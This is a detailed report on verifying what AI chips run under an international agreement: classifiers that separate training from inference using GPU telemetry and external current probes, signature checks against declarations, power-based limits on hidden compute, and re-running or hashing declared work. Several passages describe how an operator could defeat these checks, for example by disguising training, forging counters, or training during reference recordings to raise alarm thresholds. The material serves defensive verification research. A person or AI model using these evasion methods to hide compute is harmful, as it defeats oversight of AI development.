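Storage like this may become common. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) argues that fast electronics and batteries are also needed, because rescheduling jobs works over minutes or hours and the swings last a second or less. Other recent papers on reducing the swings include *EasyRider* (2026) and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). A verifier therefore couldn't treat a flat power record as suspicious, since the operator may have installed the equipment at the utility's request. But the verifier could reasonably ask why a site that supposedly only serves users needs storage designed for one-second swings, since inference on many independent servers shouldn't cause them.

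The verifier's best response is to move the meter to a point between the storage and the chips, where the power still has its original rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the rhythm to cancel it. Either option is simple if one large battery serves a whole building or row.

Choukse and colleagues think the best place for energy storage is inside each rack, where the equipment already converts power to direct current. A site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, and each would need its own meter between the storage and the GPUs. A verifier that metered only a random sample of racks would have a good chance of noticing a training run that used most of the site, but could easily miss one that used a few dozen racks.

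## What sensors and counters on a single GPU show

Measuring each GPU separately brings the verifier closer to the chips than a meter in every rack does. Software on the server can collect the GPU's telemetry, or the verifier can clamp its own probe around the GPU's power cable and measure the current. Researchers tested both methods in 2026 and could distinguish training from inference well with either one in the laboratory. The choice between them depends mainly on whom the verifier has to trust and how many chips it can reach.

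### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia has provided on its GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016. These record how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and its server. The researchers read each counter once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the GPU. A more detailed profiling tool they cite makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

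The 1,404 runs covered 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. The 867 training runs included image classifiers, fine-tuning and language models of up to 70 billion parameters split across several GPUs. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

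The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree puts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes on the answer. The forest takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and decides only whether the GPU was training. Rahman and Tajdari report these results for runs that they kept out of the fitting data:

- Accuracy was 98.2 percent, meaning the share of all windows that the classifier labeled correctly.
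- Recall was 98.9 percent, meaning the share of training windows that it labeled as training.
- The false-alarm rate was 3.06 percent per window, meaning the share of other windows that it wrongly labeled as training.

A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a GPU that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were spread evenly across programs. A large fleet would multiply that number. But the classifier probably mislabels a few programs repeatedly and the rest rarely. The 3.06 percent also combines inference with mining, rendering and idle GPUs, so the rate for inference alone could be higher.

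The researchers ran each workload about nine times on average, so the classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the program it was classifying. In a separate test on undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari held out every run of a program from training, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. A classifier that had only memorized particular programs would have done much worse. A more serious gap is that they didn't test inference serving many users at once, which is the main thing an inference data center does. They acknowledge this omission.

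### Which patterns distinguish training

A single snapshot of a GPU isn't enough to tell training from inference. One measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Training has a high intensity, but so does any inference that processes many tokens or images at once. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training programs on an H100, and 101 of them (35 percent) had intensities within the range of training. Prefill in a 32-bit number format matched training almost exactly, while decode was well outside the training range.

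The classifier therefore also uses changes over time. It calculates 166 features from each window, most of which are simple summaries of one counter, such as its average, range or coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). Others measure regularity. For example, the autocorrelation of power at a lag of 10 seconds measures how closely each reading resembles the one 10 seconds before, so it is high for a job that repeats every 10 seconds. The classifier also uses the growth of memory use at the start of a job and how closely power and memory use rise and fall together.

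No single feature is enough to tell inference from training. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with a fixed weight for each, reached 89.8 percent accuracy on the same data.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari classify jobs in two steps. The first forest uses every feature to classify a job as AI work or not. If it is AI work, a second forest classifies it as training or not, without using the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. The second forest therefore can't rely on a rule such as "an H100 drawing 600 watts is training", which would fail on other chips and on heavy prefill.

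The argument that an operator can't remove the extra energy use of training doesn't help much here. To tell training from prefill by energy alone, a verifier would have to know how many tokens the GPU had processed, and none of the nine counters records that.

One reading per second is also too slow to follow training steps shorter than two seconds, so the classifier must get much of its information from slower patterns, such as repeated passes through a small data set or pauses to test the model. Frontier pre-training may not show all of these patterns, since a developer with trillions of tokens has less need to repeat data.

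### Transfer to other chips

A regulator can't collect examples from every new GPU before operators install it, so Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the classifier worked on unfamiliar hardware. They fitted it to data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each model had been the one left out. Accuracy was 100 percent for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4 percent for the B200.

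The classifier worked less well when it was fitted to only one GPU model. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when it was fitted to one data center GPU and tested on another. When it was fitted to a consumer GPU and tested on a data center GPU, accuracy often fell below 50 percent, worse than random guessing. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of data center chips, though not from all of them.

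The transfer test may have been easier than it looks. On the laptop GPU, the classifier was 95.1 percent accurate when fitted to that chip's own data and 100 percent accurate when fitted to data from the other eight, probably because those eight had run many of the same programs. The test is good evidence that the classifier can handle a new chip, but a real data center may have a new chip and new software together. All nine GPUs came from Nvidia. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from AMD and Huawei have their own counters, which Rahman and Tajdari leave to future work.

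### Current measured from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp measured one signal instead of nine, but sampled it ten million times a second. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that surrounds a cable and responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. The coil needs no connection to the GPU's software. Because it responds only to changes in current, it shows how the GPU's power draw fluctuates but not its average.

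One dataset contains 930 five-second traces from a single H200 GPU. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model was recorded during inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters), and gradient accumulation (which combines the gradients from several batches before each update). The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

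A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were absent from its fitting data. Training made up 55 percent of the traces, so a classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score that gives each class equal weight. For one class, it combines precision P (the share of traces given that label that really belong to the class) and recall R:

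F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The average over the three classes was 0.955, so the high accuracy doesn't depend on the largest class alone.

The inference traces are forward passes on batches of the same size as in training, so the two kinds of run differ only in the backward pass and the weight update. This makes the test strict in one respect, since these forward passes are essentially prefill, the kind of inference that most resembles training. But the traces include no decode, which is a large part of what a serving GPU does.

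### The mark of the optimizer update

In Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, training stood out most during the optimizer update, when the GPU mostly moves data and does little arithmetic.

A rough calculation shows how long that takes. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running statistics for every parameter. To update one parameter, the GPU reads four numbers (the parameter, its gradient and the two statistics) and writes three back. At 16 bits per number, that comes to 14 bytes, so the whole update moves

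8 billion × 14 bytes = 112 GB.

An H100 needs about 33 milliseconds to move that much data. The arithmetic, perhaps a dozen operations per parameter, would take only a millisecond or two. The processor therefore spends most of the update waiting for data, and the GPU draws less current.

The forward and backward passes take much longer. Most models in the study trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, which for this model means

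6 × 8 billion × 4,096 ≈ 2 × 10^14 FLOP,

or about 0.6 seconds at 34 percent of an H100's top speed. The current would therefore dip once or twice a second, for about 33 milliseconds each time. A counter read once a second would usually miss such a dip, while the probe takes about 330,000 samples during it.

To measure the dip, Gargiulo and Kulp compare the lowest 20-millisecond average in a trace with the trace's median:

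depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

The depth of the dip is close to 0 for a trace that contains only forward and backward passes, and generally larger for one that contains an update. A GPU that briefly goes idle also causes a dip, so the method also uses the frequencies within the dip. During an update, most of the remaining fluctuation is slow, whereas an idle GPU produces mostly fast electrical noise.

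The probe could be much slower than the one used, because almost all the useful fluctuation was below 20,000 cycles per second. Keeping only one sample in 256 lowered accuracy from 96.6 to 94.6 percent.

Detection stayed high against most disguises in both studies, but it fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case and to 48–88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that restored detection to at least 98 percent in their case. They tuned the rule so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, but when they tuned it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it caused a few.

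Kimpson later showed that a classifier's results can depend heavily on the examples used to fit it. He fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their recordings, one with the disguised runs and one without, then tested both on his own recordings of a small language model on an H200. Both versions identified all the ordinary training, and neither labeled decode as training. The version fitted without disguised runs labeled 2.4 percent of prefill windows as training but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The version fitted with them detected all three but labeled every prefill window as training.

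That second version would be useless at a site with racks that only do prefill. The comparison is imperfect, because Kimpson sampled more slowly and his versions reached 91 percent on the original recordings rather than 97. Still, a regulator could not know in advance which of these errors to expect.

### Who controls the readings

A cloud provider can use telemetry today because it controls the system its customers' programs run on. The readings are accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by one desktop GPU with the power measured at the wall socket. In ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported.

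Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that an operator with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no built-in log that its owner can't alter. A better classifier doesn't help if the operator can replace the readings with ones from another job.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that telemetry would need:

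- The monitoring software has to read the counters by a route that the operator can't tamper with.
- The GPU has to sign the readings, so that nobody can substitute others or replay old ones on the way to the verifier.
- The server has to prove that it is running the approved monitoring software and not a version that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant routes and monitoring firmware of this kind don't exist yet. Nvidia has some of the groundwork in place with a service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on each server sends GPU readings to the company. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the GPU also signs a record of its firmware and configuration, which Nvidia checks against the expected values. This check can confirm that a GPU is genuine and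 has approved firmware. But the power and temperature readings still come from a program on the operator's server, and an inspector would need the same assurance for those.

The service began as an opt-in Nvidia tool for keeping GPUs running efficiently. In November 2026, the company said it would make the service mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. The purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips for US export audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This gives governments a precedent for requiring software on customers' GPUs, but only to check where the chips are, not what they run.

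Monfared and colleagues are skeptical that confidential computing would solve the problem. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep a server's owner from seeing or changing what runs inside a protected area. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections on ordinary processors, and Nvidia says that its own version doesn't cover advanced physical attacks. That exclusion matters more for a treaty, under which a government might have the chips in its own laboratory for years, than for a company protecting its data from a cloud provider.

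Monfared and colleagues propose testing the GPU instead of trusting its counters. The verifier sends it a task at an unpredictable moment, such as multiplying two random matrices, and measures how long the correct answer takes. Another job running on the GPU can delay the answer. A related test measures memory access time to check whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since access is slower if the data is elsewhere. These tests take computing time away from the operator's work, and the researchers present them as rough indicators, not proofs. The tests can show that a GPU is busy, but training and serving cause similar delays.

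A probe avoids most of this, because its readings never pass through the operator's hardware or software. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could add external sensors to existing data centers and physically secure them. But probes require access to the site. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that they would also need their own tamper protection and probably a continuous presence on site. A country that won't let foreign inspectors into its data centers could accept signed telemetry but not probes.

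### From eight GPUs to 100,000

Neither study used more than eight GPUs at once, but collecting telemetry from a very large site is practical, since Nvidia's service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. At four bytes per reading, nine readings per second from each of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 3.6 MB of data per second.

Probes would produce far more data. If each took ten million two-byte samples per second, 100,000 probes would record 2 TB per second. Keeping one sample in 256 would reduce this to about 8 GB per second, and a small processor beside each probe could analyze its data.

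Attaching the probes is harder. The study used the card version of the H200, which has its own power cable. In most large AI systems, GPUs sit on modules that plug directly into a board, so there may be no separate cable to clamp. Kimpson adds that a probe on the cable misses any current the card draws through its slot, and that his study did not test one probe on several GPUs at once.

A verifier wouldn't have to probe every GPU. If a hidden training run uses 5,000 of 100,000 GPUs, the chance that 60 randomly placed probes all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. Detecting a run on 100 GPUs with the same probability would take about 3,000 probes. This method works only if the operator can't predict which GPUs the inspectors will choose and the inspectors can reach any of them at short notice.

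The larger uncertainty is whether the GPUs would produce the same signal. On a single GPU the optimizer update covers the whole model. In large runs, developers often divide the optimizer's work among all the GPUs, so that each updates only its own share of the parameters. Using the same assumptions as before (Adam, 16-bit numbers and the memory speed of an H100), the update shrinks like this:

| Training run | Parameters updated by each GPU | Length of the update |
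|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters on 1 GPU | 8 billion | 33 milliseconds |
| 70 billion parameters on 8 GPUs | 8.75 billion | 37 milliseconds |
| 405 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs | 25 million | 0.1 milliseconds |

Real updates take somewhat longer, partly because many developers store some of these numbers in 32 bits. Even so, a dip lasting a fraction of a millisecond would nearly disappear in a 20-millisecond average. This dip, the best sign of training on one GPU, could therefore be among the weakest signs in a frontier run. Tests on eight GPUs wouldn't reveal this problem, because each GPU still updates billions of parameters.

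Training steps can also last longer than those Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. They kept each step within the five-second recording window, so every training trace contained at least one complete update. Llama 3.1 405B's steps took 6.2 seconds, so some five-second recordings of that run would contain no update. Longer recordings would easily solve this.

Other signs of training grow stronger as runs get larger. The pauses for exchanging gradients would remain even if the weight update became too short to detect, and Rahman and Tajdari expect this communication to keep large training runs distinctive. They say their classifier learned to recognize traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, but none of their nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected side effects, such as changes in power draw and processor use. The same side effects should appear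 on GPUs in a larger cluster, which is somewhat encouraging, but data from NVLink counters would be better evidence.

Classifying more GPUs separately doesn't necessarily make the overall result more reliable. If 10,000 GPUs all run the same prefill program, a classifier that mistakes it for training on one GPU will probably make the same mistake on the others. Comparing the GPUs with one another would provide more information, because it would show whether they all pause at the same moment.

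### What the readings reveal about customers

Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it doesn't include the model's parameters, its training data or the program's code. This is an advantage over inspecting the software, but they don't test how much someone could infer from the readings. For example, memory use alone puts an upper limit on the model's size.

Other research gives more reason for caution. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which observers recovered a neural network's design from a GPU's magnetic field, and others in which they did so from power and energy readings available to software. Those readings are similar to the counters that Rahman and Tajdari use. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that recovered a model's parameters and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routes its tokens. These attacks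 typically require much more detailed measurements than one reading per second, so slow telemetry is probably safer than a fast probe. An AI company would still have good reason to object if a rival government stored millions of samples per second from the company's chips.

The verifier can reduce the risk by analyzing the readings inside a sealed device at the site and taking away only the result, such as "training" or "inference". Slower sampling would help too, and Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that it reduces accuracy only slightly. Neither study tested how much a slower recording would still reveal. But a sealed device makes mistakes harder to resolve. If it labels a customer's prefill as training, the customer will want someone to examine the original recording, and the device would have to keep it until the dispute ended.

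## Checking a facility against its operator's declaration

A verifier who has the operator's declaration can check whether a facility is running the declared work, which is easier than using a classifier to detect training. The classifier needs examples of training that resemble what the operator really runs, including the ways the operator might disguise it. If the operator declares that a group of GPUs serves one particular model, the verifier only has to know what serving that model looks like. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work, because anything other than the declared work is a reason to investigate, even if nobody has seen it before.

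A verifier can also use the declaration to check how much of a site's chip time the declared work used. If it used nearly all of it, little was left for a hidden training run. But the verifier needs proof that the declared work ran, which is harder to get than a power reading.

### Recording what permitted work looks like

Scher and Thiergart proposed checking chips against recorded "signatures". An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code and confirms what the chips are running, for example Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s. Meanwhile, the inspector records the chips' power draw, network traffic or other outside measurements, which become the workload's signature. The inspector then gives up access to the code, and the verifier compares later measurements with the signature. If they stop matching, an inspector examines the code again.

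The main advantage is that the examples come from the site itself, so they match the operator's models, software and chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that a capable government could make training look like inference in general, with trade-offs it would accept. Making training look like a particular service on a particular cluster should be much harder.

Signatures reveal less than permanent access to the code would. A model's power draw should be much the same whether it answers questions about sports or about cybersecurity, so inspectors could make their recordings with harmless prompts and never see the sensitive ones. They would still see valuable code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live at the site and have limited contact with their home country until their knowledge was out of date. The operator would also have to let them back in for every new kind of workload,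 although a small number of popular models probably accounts for much of the world's inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a variant, which Kimpson describes as a hybrid. The verifier records the signatures on its own hardware, so inspectors don't need to visit the operator's machines, but signatures recorded on the verifier's chips have to be valid for the operator's chips too.

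Scher and Thiergart thought signatures could be ready within two years. They left several basic questions open, such as how stable a signature is over time, how many a site would need, and how often honest work would set off an alarm.

### A test on one GPU

Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check based on measurements from outside the chip, so he ran one. He clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The declared activities were decode, prefill and idling.

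Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of how the current fluctuated in each. He then trained an isolation forest on declared work only. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and identifies unusual windows by how few splits it takes to isolate them. He used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for flagging a window as unusual, so that 5 percent of the windows in those recordings would exceed it.

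The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. He also ran it continuously on a day of recordings not used for fitting. A new window started every second, and an alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. That day included 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

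A classifier that Kimpson fitted to labelled examples on the same GPU also found all 188 episodes. But it raised three alarms on declared decode, whereas the signature check raised none.

The signature check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and decoding for less than half an hour. That is so little decoding that the true rate during decode could be as high as about six alarms per hour. The test day included no declared prefill, the kind of inference that most resembles training, so there is no independent measurement of false alarms during prefill.

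Even at one alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, a verifier with 60 probes, enough for a good chance of finding a run on 5,000 of a site's 100,000 GPUs, would get about 160 alarms a day for inspectors to check. A verifier looking for runs that last weeks could wait much longer than a few seconds before raising an alarm, which should reduce that number. The strictest rule Kimpson tried, which required all five of five windows to be flagged, still caught every episode.

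The margin between declared and hidden work was small. The forest gives more unusual work a higher score. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from resampled recordings, it rose as high as 0.641. A different model or a busier service could easily eliminate a margin that small.

Several conditions also favored the verifier. Nobody adjusted the hidden training to defeat this check, and the test left out the disguise that had reduced detection most in earlier studies. The declaration covered only one small model on one GPU, so it was much simpler than one from a company serving many models to millions of users. Kimpson didn't test how the reference recordings would have to grow to cover such a company.

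### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson calls the recordings of declared work the reference. Some of these recordings train the forest to recognize what is normal, and others set the threshold. Mistakes in either set can ruin the check, and the most dangerous ones leave no visible sign.

Suppose the operator declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. Nobody has cheated, but the monitor has no data from an idle GPU. In Kimpson's test, such a monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle. These false alarms made it useless, but the verifier would notice the problem and fix it.

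Leaving idling out of only part of the data did more harm. Kimpson omitted it from the recordings used to fit the forest but included it in those used to set the threshold. The forest then scored idle windows as very unusual, so the threshold had to rise from 0.629 to 0.786 to let most of them through. AI training scored below the new threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so to the verifier it would have looked like a working monitor at an honest operator's site.

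An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training during the recording session. Kimpson used 340 windows of declared work to set the threshold so that 5 percent of them, or 17, would lie above it. If about 5 percent of the windows contain training, they can make up all of those above the threshold, which then rises into the range of training scores. In his test, adding 18 training windows was enough to hide the run that most resembled declared work. The forest is fitted to the other set of recordings, so training in that set leads it to treat training as normal. When training made up 7 percent of that set, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

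Kimpson recommends four precautions:

- Inspectors should witness the recording and make sure that the operator can't train during it.
- They should record on several days. A reference from one short session wrongly flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent from the same run.
- They should hold back some recordings of each declared workload and check that the monitor accepts them.
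- They should run some known training as a control and check that the monitor flags it.

The control reveals some failures immediately. The monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, whereas a working one flagged all of it. But after Kimpson added the 18 training windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training and missed the better-hidden run. A useful control therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. To design one, the verifier still has to think about how an operator might cheat, but the method needs examples of cheating only to test the monitor, not to fit it.

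Arms inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by comparing its measurements with those of a known warhead, called a template. According to work that Kimpson cites, the hard part is proving that the template is authentic. Similarly, a verifier of AI workloads has to prove that the reference recording contains no training, although it is made on a GPU that the operator controls.

### What an alarm means

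An alarm from a signature check indicates undeclared activity, which may not be training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time that the GPU ran programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that calculated updates but discarded them all, so it trained no model. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because training and non-AI programs scored in the same range.

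Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. When inspectors find an anomaly, they ask the country for an explanation. The country may have a good one, so an anomaly doesn't by itself show that it has broken its agreement. Similarly, an AI operator might have made an honest mistake or had to depart from the declared work for technical reasons.

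Checking against a declaration suits a site that runs a few stable services. It would work badly for a cloud company whose customers start new programs every hour, because each program would need a declaration and a recording before it ran. Even a stable site's operator would have to report changes unrelated to training, such as new serving software, if they altered the current enough to set off alarms.

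### How much work a power meter can miss

A signature check can show that something undeclared happened, but not how much computation it involved. Kimpson and colleagues address the amount in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They start from a simple relation:

P = rF + P₀

A chip's power draw is P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations it performs per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as current leaking through idle circuits. If r and P₀ were fixed, a verifier could read P from a meter and calculate F.

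The energy per operation depends on how many transistors switch and at what voltage. In tests on an A100, changing the number format from 8-bit to 32-bit raised the energy per operation 13.5-fold. Changing the values being multiplied made a difference of almost a factor of two, because multiplying zeros switches very few transistors. Voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed, probably adds another factor of about 1.5, but this figure comes from general device physics because the clock couldn't be controlled in the tests. Overall, one operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the same meter reading could come from a small number of high-energy operations or a large number of low-energy ones.

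Kimpson and colleagues summarize the resulting uncertainty in a number, β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power record, divided by the most computation the machine could do in the same time using the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could be hiding computation equal to up to a tenth of that maximum.

For example, suppose an operator declares that one A100 ran 16-bit work at 42 percent of its top speed, and that the verifier can confirm the format. The chip's top speed in that format is 312 trillion operations per second, so the declared speed is 131 trillion.

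- At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the declared work would draw between 144 and 287 watts.
- The rest of the chip would draw between 60 and 101 watts.

An honest operator could therefore draw as little as 204 watts or as much as 388. The verifier has to accept the higher figure, which leaves 184 watts that might be powering something else. The least energy the researchers measured for an operation was 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second. Dividing by 312 trillion gives β = 1.16, which is more than a whole machine's worth of computation.

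This is possible because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The declared work takes up 42 percent of the time, and in the remaining 58 percent the chip could average 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second, almost exactly what the spare power allows. That is why 42 percent is the worst case. A less busy chip gives the operator less declared work to hide behind, and a busier one leaves less time. In general, β is the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

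- energy limit = [h × (r_max − r_min) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden
- time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the declared share of the machine's capacity, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the other power. F_max is the top speed, r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation, and γ is how many times faster the hidden number format runs. If h is 1, the time limit is zero, because a fully occupied machine has no capacity left for hidden operations.

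The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the lowest overhead with the declared and hidden work that use the least energy, and a real program may not achieve all three together. In a test on an A100, the researchers got 0.41 of a machine's work past the energy check. The true worst case for that chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be far too much for a verifier to accept.

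### What would bring the limit down

A verifier who knows more than the meter reading can reduce β considerably. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it takes | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as a real 8-bit language model | 0.071 |
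| The chip was warm and had its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, but it works only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator's chip ran at. Otherwise the unknown voltage brings back most of the uncertainty, and β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that verifiers currently have no way to observe the clock that an operator couldn't falsify. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, since circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch, but this is still only an idea.

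The step from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the operator wants to do. The 0.51-picojoule operations were multiplications by zero, which are useless. When the researchers ran part of a trained language model on real text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy would allow only a fifth as much hidden work. It is reasonable to assume that a developer secretly training a language model would need at least that much energy per operation, but the figure comes from two configurations of one model, and a meter can't confirm the assumption.

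The measurements also leave room for doubt. The researchers used the A100's own energy counter instead of an external meter. They assumed the verifier's chips would match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. A few A100s of the same type did agree to within 2 or 3 percent, but nobody has measured the difference between chips of different types. There is also no version of the calculation for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread work over thousands of chips.

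If the 0.059 figure did carry over to a site of 100,000 GPUs, it would equal the work of 5,900 GPUs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. A power meter could therefore limit hidden work at a large site, but even under the most favorable assumptions it couldn't rule out a substantial training run.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The calculation of β also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm. A verifier could check this by repeating part of the work.

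For declared training, Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the operator saves periodic copies of the model, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. The verifier picks a short segment, repeats the training steps from one saved copy, and checks that they lead to the next. Chips could also store occasional snapshots of their own memory, which the declared run would have to match. If the rules require every run to start from random parameters that the verifier can reproduce, an operator can't pass off one large run as several small ones.

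For inference, the operator would keep the prompts, answers and settings, and the verifier would rerun some of the prompts. Scher and Thiergart also mention watching for changes to parameters in memory as a possible sign of training, but they don't know how to implement this or how reliable it would be.

Repeating inference exactly is hard because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. GPUs also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next token. *DiFR* (2025) handles the randomness by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, which leaves the provider very little freedom over its output. The verifier then replays a random sample of answers on an implementation it trusts. This already works for openly available models if the customer asks for answers without randomness, and the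 paper includes a small test on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

A check must either tolerate small rounding differences or use software that eliminates them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training or inference into blocks. The provider records a fingerprint of each block, and the customer recalculates selected blocks inside protected hardware, accepting small differences. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has published software that produces identical results every time, supposedly with little loss of speed, so the need for tolerance may shrink.

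The harder requirement is a place to re-run the computation. The operator has to hand over its model and, for inference, its users' conversations, so Scher and Thiergart call for a data center that both sides trust not to leak. They estimate that creating one would take one to six years and might require new chips. Cankaya and colleagues mention a cheaper option, which is to use ordinary machines that neither side trusts and control every cable through which information could leave.

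### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A verifier who re-runs only what the operator chooses to provide will not find hidden work, so the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check.

Cankaya and colleagues propose checking an operator's declaration with network taps on the data center's outside links. A device at each tap calculates a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short string of characters that would change if the data changed and can't be turned back into the data. The verifier stores the hashes and the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks a hash at random, and the operator must send the matching prompts and answers to a trusted facility. The facility runs the prompts again and checks that the results produce the same hash. A splitter on the cable to the verifier lets the operator confirm that only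 hashes are leaving.

As with randomly placed probes, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second and send every token in its own 200-byte package. The operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes per year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), on hard disks costing around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. If every token had its own hash, the hashes would take another 200 petabytes.

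One hash per token would also be bad for privacy. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash them all in advance and read users' answers by looking up each hash. Hashing at least ten tokens together would prevent this and save storage. But checking a larger group takes more computation, because the facility has to reproduce the whole group, which would mean repeating a month of work if it made only one hash per month.

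So far, this system is only a design. Its components all exist, and stock exchanges already use one of them, network taps, to record and time-stamp every trade. But Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated part of the system in software. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100,000.

The device is designed to stop the results of hidden training from leaving through the monitored cables, but even a working device would not directly prevent the training itself. In the researchers' worst-case estimate, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days by exploiting the tolerance allowed in re-running. They consider this the biggest remaining weakness and expect exactly repeatable inference to remove most of it.

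### What a matching answer proves

Most research on verifying inference began as an effort to detect whether a company was charging for a large model but secretly answering with a cheaper one. Detecting this substitution doesn't necessarily show what a particular GPU was doing.

Some methods compare a model's intermediate results with those from a re-run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a match shows only that the model could have processed the text, because the provider might have produced the text in some other way and calculated the matching results afterwards.

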